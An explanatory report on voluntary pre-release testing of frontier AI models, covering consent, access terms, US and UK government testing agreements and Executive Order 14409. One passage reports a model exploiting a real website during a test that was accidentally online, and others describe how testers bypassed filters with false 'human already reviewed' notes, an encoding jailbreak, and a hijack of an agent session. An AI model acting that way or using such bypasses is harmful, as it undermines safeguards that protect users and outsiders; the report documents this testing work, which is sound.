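# Voluntary testing of AI systems before release: consent, disclosure and conflicts of interest

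## What voluntary testing before release involves

Pre-deployment testing examines an AI system's abilities, behaviour or safeguards before its developer releases it. A test might check whether a model can help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon, or whether users can get round its refusals. AI companies do much of this testing themselves. Since 2023 the largest have also let outsiders do it, mostly without any law requiring it.

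The developer is the company that builds the model, and the evaluator is whoever runs the test. The evaluator may be a government body, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute) or the US Commerce Department's testing centre (CAISI, which became CAISSI in 2026). It may also be a non-profit such as METR, which measures how long a task an AI system can complete on its own, or a security firm such as Irregular. Governments that run no tests may still want the results so they can prepare for new risks. The outcome matters a great deal to users, who usually have no part in the arrangement. A test can also affect outsiders, the people and organisations that don't build, test or use the model.

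### Origins

The practice grew out of three sets of promises. On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to test their systems before release, partly through independent experts, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The full text, published as the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), covered only models more powerful than any then on the market. The companies also promised to publish a report on each major release, including dangerous-capability results as far as it was responsible to publish them, but the text appointed nobody to judge what was responsible. The White House presented the commitments as a first step towards binding rules.

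In November 2023 the British government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. On the second day, ten countries, the European Union and a group of developers agreed to collaborate on testing new models before and after release, and Britain launched the institute that is now AISI. In the statement from that session, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), governments recognised their growing role in ensuring that outside evaluations happen, but no company committed to handing over a particular model. The UK government's summary of the whole summit described a stronger agreement, to "state-led testing" of the next generation of models before release.

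Sixteen organisations signed a further set of pledges at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) added commitments to set thresholds at which a severe risk became intolerable and, in the extreme case, not to release a model whose risks the company could not bring below them. The text was much looser on outside testing. Companies would consider external evaluations "as appropriate" and explain "how, if at all" outsiders took part in assessing risks, so a company that involved no outsiders could keep the second promise by saying so.

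### One model, from offer to report

Suppose a company called Alder has nearly finished a new model and plans to release it in six weeks.

The developer begins by offering the model to an evaluator of its choice. This is often an early checkpoint, a copy saved partway through development. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI reported that it gave outside testers of its o3 model both early checkpoints and the final candidates for launch. Testing the final candidates matters because a model can change a good deal in its last weeks of development. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn that the version an evaluator examines may differ too much from the one users get.

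Alder and the evaluator then agree on which dangers to test for, which version of the model to use, how long the testing will last, and what happens to the results. Evaluators may also set conditions. AISI, for instance, wants guarantees that developers will not log its tests, since a company that kept the questions could end up training its next model on them. The public rarely sees these terms. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes one-off contracts under which developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment.

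The evaluator then runs the test. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes three stages, each requiring more effort than the last. Automated tests come first and take one to two weeks, including checks and a report. If they suggest a worrying gain in ability, AISI spends another week or two on manual work, looking for abilities the automated tests missed. If that work produces serious findings, or the model shows a large jump in ability, specialists probe it for several weeks. All three stages together could easily take longer than Alder's six weeks. To save time, AISI designs its experiments and drafts the form of the report before the model arrives. Real test windows have been shorter than Alder's. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had one week each with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the European Union's code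 of practice for general-purpose AI, at least twenty working days is appropriate for most evaluations.

The evaluator now gives Alder its findings. Suppose they show that the model can carry out a fairly difficult computer intrusion, and that a certain style of prompt gets it past its refusals. Alder can fix the fault and ask for another test, restrict the release (perhaps to customers it has vetted), release the model as planned, or hold it back. Alder makes this decision, not the evaluator. AISI considers the science too young for its tests to certify that a system is safe, and under the Seoul pledges the company even sets the threshold for holding a model back. The findings can help Alder make an informed choice, but only if they arrive before it has decided.

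The last step is the public report. Developers usually release a new model with a "system card", a document describing its abilities and risks, and Alder's includes a few paragraphs on the outside test. The evaluator may publish a longer account. Brundage and colleagues propose that full reports go to a company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, with summaries or redacted versions for everyone else. Redaction can be justified, for example to withhold instructions for defeating a safeguard, but an outsider reading the short version can't easily tell whether the cuts protected the public or the company.

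### Four permissions

Alder's agreement combined four permissions that can be granted separately: whether anyone may test the model, what access testers get, who receives the results, and what anyone may publish.

Alder might let AISI test only the version of the model meant for customers. It might supply a version without refusals but insist that the findings go only to its own safety team, so that AISI could not pass them to ministers. Or it might let ministers see all the findings but forbid publication. It might also allow AISI to publish a summary but remove the result least favourable to Alder.

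OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's agreements with testers. By default, OpenAI gives outside testers models that are ready, or nearly ready, for the public, and it grants deeper access where a test requires it. Testers sign non-disclosure agreements. They may publish research from the work if the use is not commercial, the research discloses nothing confidential, and OpenAI has approved the text in writing. Confidential information includes the terms of the agreement and the outputs of any model version that is not public on the proposed publication date. A version without safeguards normally never reaches the public, so on a plain reading, what a tester learns from it stays confidential even after the launch unless OpenAI agrees otherwise.

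OpenAI says this publication review is meant to protect confidentiality and ensure factual accuracy. In its favour, it has cleared detailed reports by METR, Irregular and Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems. But OpenAI can also refuse approval, and readers who see only the approved reports cannot tell how many, if any, it has refused.

Testers, as well as developers, sometimes withhold results. UK AISI's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* explains that the institute cannot publish all its results because they often contain sensitive material.

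So the public learns very little from the bare claim that an outside body tested a model before release. The claim would be true of Alder even if the company had granted the first permission and restricted the other three as much as possible.

### Testing with and without safeguards

The choice of access determines what testers can find out. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests and can add separate filters that screen its inputs and outputs. Safeguards-off access gives testers a version in which the developer has reduced or removed these protections. One common form is the "helpful-only" model, which answers any request, harmful or not. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* notes that developers frequently supply the US government's testers with such versions.

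Suppose an evaluator gives Alder's release version a hundred computer intrusion tasks, and the model completes three and refuses ninety. The evaluator can't tell from this result whether the model lacks the skill or declines to use it. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) lists refusals among the things that can hide an ability, and recommends that evaluators report how many results were affected by refusals.

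The evaluator then gives the same tasks to the safeguards-off version, which completes sixty. This shows that the model has the skill and that Alder's safeguards do most of the work of keeping it from users, so how hard those safeguards are to defeat matters a great deal. If the safeguards-off version had completed only four tasks, a broken safeguard would have been much less worrying, at least for this kind of harm.

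Testing a model with its safeguards off can't show how hard those safeguards are to defeat. To find that out, the evaluator must attack the release version as a determined user would, with the filters and tools that customers will have. Only the release version can show whether the safeguards also block legitimate requests, such as a network administrator's questions about her own system. A frightening result from a model without safeguards is no evidence that the product will behave that way in ordinary use.

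AISI therefore asks for both versions, the ability to switch safeguards on and off, and permission to fine-tune the model (train it further on data the evaluator chooses). Charnock and colleagues argue that fine-tuning gives a more reliable upper estimate of what a model can do, and is especially valuable when customers will be able to modify the model themselves.

Even so, sixty out of a hundred is best read as "at least sixty, with these tools and this much effort". OpenAI cites an AISI cyber test in which raising the limit on how much text the model could process from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest limit AISI tried.

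### The consent of people other than the developer

The discussion so far covers developer consent, which is a company's permission to examine its product. Some tests also need human participants. In a human uplift study, researchers give volunteers a task, let some of them use the AI system, and measure whether it helps them do better than existing tools such as internet search. AISI has run such studies with novices and computer science students on tasks related to potential harms, and it stresses that the tasks themselves must not be harmful.

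Volunteers in such a study should give informed consent, which means they are told what the study involves and can refuse or leave. Alder cannot consent for them by signing a contract. A volunteer has not given informed consent if she believes she is trying out a study aid when the researchers are measuring whether a beginner can follow a hazardous laboratory procedure.

Outsiders are in an even weaker position, because it may not have occurred to anyone to ask for their consent. OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had exploited a real website during a test by Irregular. The test environment had been connected to the internet by mistake, and the invented target also shared its name with a real domain. The website's owner was not a party to the agreement between OpenAI and Irregular, and neither company could have consented on the owner's behalf.

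### Reasons to agree, reasons to refuse

Alder has its own reasons to want an outside test. Outside testers may have expertise that it lacks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points to highly specialised or classified fields in which a developer may not have the necessary data or knowledge. For example, a software company can't easily work out which details of weapons design are dangerous. Outside testing can also help a company repair faults early. OpenAI gave CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks for its user, as part of a joint effort to find and fix security weaknesses, although CAISI's attacks on the system came after its release, so not every repair came before launch. An outside test can also add credibility, because customers may discount a company's praise of its own product. When Microsoft signed an agreement with CAISI in May 2026, it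 called rigorous testing "essential to building trust and confidence", as quoted in California Insider's *Google, Microsoft, xAI Will Allow Government to Vet New AI Models*.

But tests take up staff time and can delay a launch. They can also leak secrets. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator who sees the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word may be able to work out details of its size and design, and that evaluators who work with several developers could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. An alarming finding may reach the newspapers. Alder's lawyers might also raise liability, because if Alder receives a written warning, releases the model anyway and someone comes to harm, the warning could become evidence that the company knew of the risk. This creates an uncomfortable incentive not to ask for a test, since a company that never asked would have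 no such warning in its files.

Charnock and colleagues think that safeguards borrowed from other industries, such as temporary accounts and a dedicated liaison officer, can likely deal with the security and staffing problems. They add that the benefits of wider access might outweigh the drawbacks, since companies already volunteer for outside assessments. This inference seems weak, because companies choose how much access to give in those assessments, and their willingness to take part is weak evidence of whether they would find deeper access worthwhile.

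Testing is voluntary if no law requires it, but how freely Alder chooses it depends on what it would lose by refusing. If it would lose only some expert help and a line in its system card, the choice is free in any ordinary sense. The choice is less free if Alder's largest customer buys only from developers who accept outside tests. Brundage and colleagues would like governments to create this kind of commercial pressure by writing audit requirements into their purchasing rules and requiring suppliers to carry explicit insurance for AI risks.

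Companies faced political pressure to volunteer from the start. When the White House announced the seven companies' pledges in July 2023, it also announced that it was drafting an executive order and would pursue legislation. The people writing the rules would have known which companies had not signed. The seven may well have wanted to sign anyway, but their signatures are a poor measure of how much they valued outside testing.

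Pressure from customers or a government to accept testing does not undermine a company's consent the way pressure would undermine a study volunteer's. A volunteer should be able to leave a study without penalty, but a company that sells a powerful product to the public has no comparable claim to be free of such demands. The pressure also seldom settles the terms of the test, so a developer that can't realistically refuse can still bargain hard over access, who receives the results, and what the evaluator may publish.

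## The United States government's testing agreements

The US government tests new AI models through a small centre in NIST, the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. The centre has had three names since 2023. President Biden's administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump ordered officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). As FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* noted in June 2026, Congress had never formally authorised the centre,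 so an administration could rename or redirect it without new legislation.

### From two companies to five

The centre made its first agreements in 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. They covered joint safety assessments and research into reducing risks, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Both companies later renegotiated them to match Trump's AI Action Plan, a July 2025 policy paper that gave CAISI the lead in national-security assessments of AI models. On 5 May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* concluded that every major American developer now took part. That conclusion leaves out Meta and Amazon, which both signed the White House pledges of 2023.

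The three newcomers may have signed partly because they expected government review to become compulsory. A day earlier, news outlets had reported that the administration was considering an executive order to require it. Officials were alarmed by Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at breaking into computer systems. Signing voluntary agreements first could make compulsory review look unnecessary.

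By 11 May the announcement of the agreements was gone from the Commerce Department's website, and the department did not immediately explain why, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). A month later, Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, cited people familiar with the matter who said White House officials had ordered the removal while they finished the executive order. The text of the announcement is still available on a press-release service.

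### The terms

Most of what the public knows about the terms comes from that announcement. In it, NIST says the government may evaluate models before and after release and carry out related research. Developers often supply versions of their models with the safeguards turned off. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security.

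The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. A good test of whether Alder's model can help design a weapon, for example, might contain secret facts about weapons design. Officials can't send those questions to Alder's servers, so they need to run the model on a secure government system, and Alder will want assurances about who can copy it there. To work on a related problem, CAISI had already joined the non-profit OpenMined in March 2026 to develop ways of evaluating AI systems while keeping data confidential (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*).

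Secrecy makes the results harder to use, though. If Alder's engineers have no security clearance, the centre may be able to tell them that the model gave dangerous help with a certain subject, but not which answers were dangerous or why. The engineers could then guess which answers to block, or have the model refuse the whole subject, which would make it less useful to legitimate users.

By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that remained unreleased. Those unreleased models don't show that the tests stopped something dangerous, because a developer may not have finished a model or may prefer a cheaper one. The total is also hard to interpret without knowing how long each evaluation lasted or how many covered the same model.

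The announcement mentions no minimum time for a test and no duty to wait for the results. No law imposes either requirement. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026, observed that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally obliged to listen to the centre.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump's administration then set up a second voluntary scheme, run by security agencies. According to *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026), the administration had prepared an executive order in May but withdrew it when technology executives had already gathered at the White House for the signing. Gizmodo published the withdrawn draft, whose provisions on a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities and on help for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities are almost identical to those in the order Trump signed on 2 June.

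The length of the government's early access seems to have been disputed. According to the technology vendor Tech Jack Solutions, the withdrawn draft set the period at 90 days. Companies reportedly wanted 14, and Trump settled on a maximum of 30. As a rough guide based on the British institute's stages of testing, 14 days would cover its automated tests and little else, 30 would usually leave time for the manual work that follows, and 90 would also allow several weeks of specialist probing.

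Section 3 of the White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, contains the rules for new models. It gave three departments 60 days to set up the scheme: the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the National Security Agency, or NSA, which gathers electronic intelligence and protects sensitive government systems) and Homeland Security (acting through CISA, the civilian cyber-defence agency). They had to consult others, including the Commerce Department through the director of NIST. The order does not mention CAISI.

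Clause (a) requires a classified benchmarking process to measure AI models' advanced cyber abilities. The departments must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting the National Cyber Director (the president's adviser on cyber policy), the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the Department of War. The list does not name the Department of Commerce, which houses the government's existing testers.

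The designation depends on cyber ability alone, so under the order's wording, a model that gave excellent advice on growing a dangerous virus but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, describes covered models more broadly, as highly capable general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones available. CAISI tests for biological and chemical dangers as well as cyber ones.

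Under the same clause, the departments are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order leaves officials to judge what is appropriate, so developers and researchers have no right to the results. Officials might have good reason to withhold something, for instance if a test exposed a flaw in a military network. But the NSA also gathers intelligence from foreign computers, and a model that is good at finding flaws could be useful for that work.

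Clause (b) describes the voluntary framework, which the departments were to design with developers. A developer may first ask the government whether a model still in development meets the designation. It would often need to ask because it can't run a classified benchmark itself.

If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Public release can come much later, although people often describe the 30 days as running up to it. Suppose Alder plans to release its model to selected banks and hospitals on 1 March and to everyone else on 1 April. The government's 30 days would run from 30 January to 1 March, and Alder would have a further month to act on any findings before the public launch. The order sets no minimum, so Alder could also comply by giving the government access on 27 February.

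The order makes access to a model subject to appropriate requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. These mostly protect the developer, which is sharing a valuable secret with people it doesn't employ. The limit on use could matter a good deal if it stops an agency that receives a model for testing from using it for other work, but the order leaves the details of that limit to the framework.

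The developer and the government may together select the trusted partners that get early access, to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure and promote secure innovation. If a model will make it easier to hack water companies, it makes sense to let those companies search for their weaknesses before its release. Joint selection also gives officials a say in which organisations get a valuable product before their competitors.

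Under clause (c) of section 3, nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing a model. This is the main legal basis for calling the scheme voluntary. But the clause restricts only what officials may do under section 3, and section 5 preserves the powers that agencies already hold under other laws. Under section 5, the order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court against the government, so Alder would have to sue under some other law if it came to believe that the framework had become a licence in practice.

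### The unpublished framework

The 60 days ended on 1 August, and the administration finished the framework on time, according to an official cited in CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. But Constantin (2026) reported on 3 August, in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Officials met AI companies on 4 August to discuss the finished text, according to Fortune (2026). The companies therefore presumably knew more about the rules than the public did.

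According to CBS News, the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. It remained so on 6 October, when Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* that two Democratic senators wanted to know how much industry had influenced it.

The benchmark can reasonably be kept secret, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them, and a hostile government could learn which attacks worry American officials most. The case for keeping the procedure secret seems much weaker. Publishing how long a review lasts, who receives the findings and whether a company can challenge a designation would not reveal any test questions.

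In a coalition letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the signatories argued that the government has a duty to share the parameters of the process. They also warned that if only the largest companies see the framework, it may strengthen those companies' position and make it easier for them to capture their regulator. A start-up preparing its first powerful model can't plan for a review if it hasn't seen the rules.

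Members of Congress have asked similar questions. In a letter dated 3 August and released by the Office of Sen. Gillibrand (2026), five Democratic senators asked the administration what public process and standards officials use to decide that a model is risky enough to restrict. They also asked which legal powers officials intend to use, including whether they would rely on export controls. The senators requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. They thought a lasting scheme needed a statute. In a later letter, Democrat Maria Cantwell and Republican Mike Rounds urged a comprehensive approach to AI safety and cyber threats, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*.

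### Who sees the results

Under the CAISI agreements, developers receive findings so that they can improve their products, and experts from other agencies can learn about the findings through the taskforce. Until June 2026, the centre also made some of its work public, including assessments of Chinese models that anyone can download.

In the week after Trump signed the order, the Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments, reportedly because the government was still implementing the order. CAISI continued to test models and work with other agencies. Some officials saw the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over testing, and some thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. This entire account relies on unnamed sources. A White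 House spokeswoman responded that the whole administration was working closely together.

The administration finished its framework at the start of August, but CAISI still wasn't publishing its research in November, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Members of Congress had been asking about the missing reports since August. A short pause to avoid contradicting the new policy would be easy to defend, since officials might not want CAISI to publish a cyber assessment one week and the NSA to classify the same information the next. A pause that continued for months after the framework was finished is harder to defend on those grounds.

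AP compares this with car safety. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls with dummies inside, shares the data with the public and sets national standards. Car buyers can look up how a car performed, but people choosing between two AI systems can't look up CAISI's findings and depend on what the developers choose to include in their own documents.

### Repairs after tests

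The best-documented fixes predate the order. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of what government testers had found in their systems.

CAISI found two new security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. An attacker who combined them with hidden instructions that hijack an AI agent could, in some circumstances, take control of the agent's computer session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day of the report.

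Anthropic had let CAISI and the British institute attack its classifiers, the filters that screen conversations for dangerous content. The testers got past an early version by inserting false notes, such as a claim that a human had already reviewed the exchange. They also found a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on many different dangerous requests. It disguised harmful exchanges by encoding them. Anthropic patched the weakness to false notes and said the jailbreak led to a deeper redesign of its safeguards. It credited the two institutes jointly, so readers can't tell how much of the work CAISI did.

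The companies' accounts are good evidence that CAISI can find problems that a developer's own staff have missed. Although the companies had an interest in presenting these partnerships as a success, the accounts are specific, and neither company gains much by inventing a flaw in its own product. The accounts are weaker evidence for testing before release, because CAISI attacked ChatGPT Agent after it was available to the public.

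There is less evidence from 2026. Transformer noted that OpenAI's document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's documents for Mythos and Fable, a related model, all listed vulnerabilities found by the British institute but none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found none, or it may have found some that the companies could not publish. The type of test may also explain part of the difference, because testing models with their safeguards off might help officials prepare for an attack without leading to any fixes the company could report.

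### The government's own interests

Government testers aren't paid by the developer, which removes one common conflict of interest, but they have others. The administration that tests AI models also wants American companies to beat Chinese ones, and CAISI also serves as industry's main point of contact in government. Transformer reported that some lawmakers had considered moving CAISI to another department, partly because the Commerce Department's mission of promoting economic growth could conflict with safety.

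The administration has also had disputes with particular companies, including Anthropic, which let the government test its models throughout. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to relax its limits on autonomous weapons, according to Tom's Hardware. A federal judge later called the designation "Orwellian". Trump and his defence secretary set out a six-month phase-out of Anthropic's products across the government, and by May two lawsuits were under way.

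In April, the White House forced out the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days in the job. Burns had worked for Anthropic and OpenAI, and had given up his Anthropic shares and moved across the country to take the post. Tom's Hardware, citing the Washington Post, attributes his removal to officials' concern about his ties to Anthropic.

The conflict of interest was real. A director who has just left a company may favour old colleagues or hope to return, and selling shares removes only the financial part of the conflict. But the administration did not apply this standard widely. Trump's first two senior AI advisers, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, came from technology investing. Removing Burns over one company during a dispute with it also gave his successor a reason to be careful about any finding in that company's favour. The successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months.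 In November the centre still had only an acting director, who was also the head of NIST.

It also has very little money. Its allocation is $10 million a year, according to AP, or about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Transformer puts the 2026 figure nearer $15 million because it includes half of a $10 million government loan spread over two years. One bill would raise the funding to $20 million, and the draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million a year.

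OpenAI has campaigned for the centre to receive more money and responsibility. It may sincerely think that expert civilian testing is good for everyone, and it also has commercial reasons to prefer testers it has known since 2024 to security officials who might delay its products. A better-funded CAISSI could serve both the public and OpenAI, but it would be awkward for the centre to owe its budget to lobbying by a company it tests.

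In October 2026 the administration planned to transfer three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told AP that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

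Some think the move could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more funding. Critics fear the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told AP that the administration was treating model safety as a security matter that calls for secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

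The hopeful view has some merit. In the summer the centre had skilled staff but almost no influence, and a tester whom nobody consults doesn't protect anyone. Britain's institute also has close ties to political leaders, since its chief technology officer advises the prime minister on AI. The American arrangement is more worrying because it is informal and public reports have stopped. If a White House official asked the centre to soften a finding about a favoured company, or to make one about Anthropic harsher, no outsider could compare the result with a published assessment.

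### How voluntary the scheme is

Events in summer 2026 showed that the government kept considerable power outside the voluntary scheme. The administration forced Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. OpenAI limited public access to GPT-5.6 after discussions with officials. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*, an account of the five senators' letter, describes both cases.

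The Commerce Department formally made the decision on Anthropic's models as a matter of export control, so it didn't need the licensing power that clause (c) withholds. Transformer describes the decision as the outcome of a struggle for influence among presidential advisers and business leaders. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline, and Fall was reportedly briefed on the model's abilities. The evaluations appear to have had little effect. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, later pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic to restore access.

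A developer like Alder therefore faces a difficult choice. If it does not submit its model for testing, officials may learn about the model's abilities after launch and restrict it when customers already depend on it. If it does, it may get useful advice and a chance to settle objections early, but officials also learn sooner about abilities that might lead them to intervene. Neither the agreements as announced nor the order guarantees that a company that cooperates may release its model. The government intervened against Anthropic even though the company had taken part since 2024.

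So Alder can refuse the test without legal punishment, but it still faces pressure from the officials who want it. This pressure isn't necessarily bad, since a government that believes a model can cripple hospitals should be able to act. The senators objected to the unpredictability, arguing that if customers can lose access to American models through a "black-box" process, they may turn to Chinese ones.

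### The American AI Security Act

A bill in Congress would replace this informal pressure with a legal duty. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat from New Jersey, and Mike Lawler, a Republican from New York, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk, the Commerce Department would write the regulations, and developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before first releasing them and again after substantial modifications. They would also have to provide information about training, safety tests and deployment plans.

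The review would cover chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well as serious cyber threats, so it would include the virus-growing model that the executive order doesn't cover. It would last 30 days, and the government could extend it once, by another 30 days. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* reported that limit on extensions when Gottheimer announced the bill in September. The developer could generally release the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations.

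Gottheimer argues that voluntary testing can't replace this kind of oversight, and that private testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to do the government's part. He has a point about clearances, since a private evaluator can't use classified weapons data without them. His objection about capacity is less convincing, given how little the government has spent on its own testers. Mandatory testing would not by itself make the results public. The NSA is more secretive than CAISI was before June, and Congress would have to require publication separately.

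The bill also lets a developer release a model if the government doesn't complete its review in time. This protects companies from an agency that delays a review for months, whether through incompetence or because someone in the White House dislikes the company. But it also makes safety depend on staffing. If five developers submit models in the same month and the NSA has enough specialists to review only three, the other two, possibly the most dangerous, could reach the public without a completed review.

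Congress could instead make developers wait until the review was complete. A shortage of reviewers would then delay products, giving companies a strong reason to lobby for more reviewers. But officials could also block a model by doing nothing, and an administration with a grudge would be tempted to do so. As a compromise, Congress could require the government to show a court some evidence of danger and get its permission before extending a review past the deadline. As introduced, the bill lets the developer release the model if the review is unfinished at the deadline, so its protection would depend heavily on whether Congress also paid for enough reviewers.

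## The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute

AISI is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. No law entitles it to see a model before release, so it has to persuade developers to give it access. *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) describes AISI as an independent evaluator and a secondary check on developers, and states that it is not a regulator. AISI chooses which models to test by estimating how dangerous they might be, based on factors such as the computing power used to train them and how widely available they will be.

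### Promises of early access

Britain was the first country to reach this kind of agreement with the leading AI companies, about six months before it founded AISI, according to a TIME feature excerpted by DiscountMags. *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, listed Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the companies that joined the Bletchley testing agreement. The published statement did not bind any of them to hand over a particular model, so people could disagree about what they had promised. *Safety first?*, by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, treated it as settled that Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic had committed to giving AISI their latest models before release.

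In spring 2024 Politico reported that most of the companies were not giving AISI access to their models before release. Google DeepMind, which is based in London, had given AISI early access, but Anthropic had released Claude 3 without giving it time to test the model, and OpenAI and Meta were about to launch models that AISI had not seen. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called pre-deployment testing a nice idea that was very difficult to implement. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, complained about having to satisfy every country separately and said Meta dealt mainly with the American institute.

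Clegg had a point, since a developer would spend a lot of time on similar tests by ten governments and probably learn little more than it would from two or three. The think tank CEPA has also warned about overlapping national schemes. But the British and American institutes had signed an agreement that April to test models jointly and share access to them, which addressed part of his objection.

In May 2024 AISI said it had seen "real engagement" from the leading companies and had tested a frontier model before its deployment. It mentioned only one such model and did not name it, so its statement fits Politico's account fairly well. Outsiders could not tell whether that account was accurate, because a company that had shared an unannounced model would probably not have wanted AISI to discuss it.

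Access improved over the following months. AISI said that by November OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had worked with it on testing their most advanced models. Before the end of the year, it published joint reports with its American counterpart on pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Hersey (2024), in *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*, reported that officials thought companies came forward because the institute was "world leading". The total of 16 is weak evidence of early access, because AISI also tests models that are already on the market.

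In 2024, Politico singled out Google for cooperating, but the company's record then got worse. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, and TIME later confirmed that AISI had not received the model beforehand. A Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME that the company did share the model with AISI, which must have happened after the launch. Google had broken no law, but campaigners organised an open letter of protest, which a former defence secretary signed.

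Google DeepMind signed a new research agreement with AISI in December 2025. Microsoft followed in May 2026 with an agreement covering tests of dangerous abilities and safeguards, according to AISI. Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* noted that Microsoft announced this agreement at the same time as its agreement with the American centre.

### The terms of access

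The developers have described what they gave AISI in more detail than AISI has. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a series of tests, begun in May 2025, in which AISI tried to get past the company's protections against biological misuse. OpenAI supplied prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and its internal guidance on what counts as misuse. It let AISI read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for danger. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts so that testers could keep attacking.

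Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists similar help from the company: models ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected, documents on how its safeguards work, a record of known weaknesses, and live scores from its filters. Testers can use the scores to see whether a failed attack came close and adjust it. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the work is voluntary and that both companies provided tools and safeguard details that are not public.

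Generous access helps AISI find faults quickly, but a real attacker would not have it, so the number of faults AISI finds overstates how many an ordinary criminal would discover.

In return, AISI offers companies secrecy. It gives each main company and each pre-release test a code name, and keeps lists of the named staff who may see each kind of material. It also hides its methods from developers to stop them preparing for the tests. In 2024 it was still working out how much of its method a company needs to see to trust the results, and how to tell a company about a finding that touches on national security.

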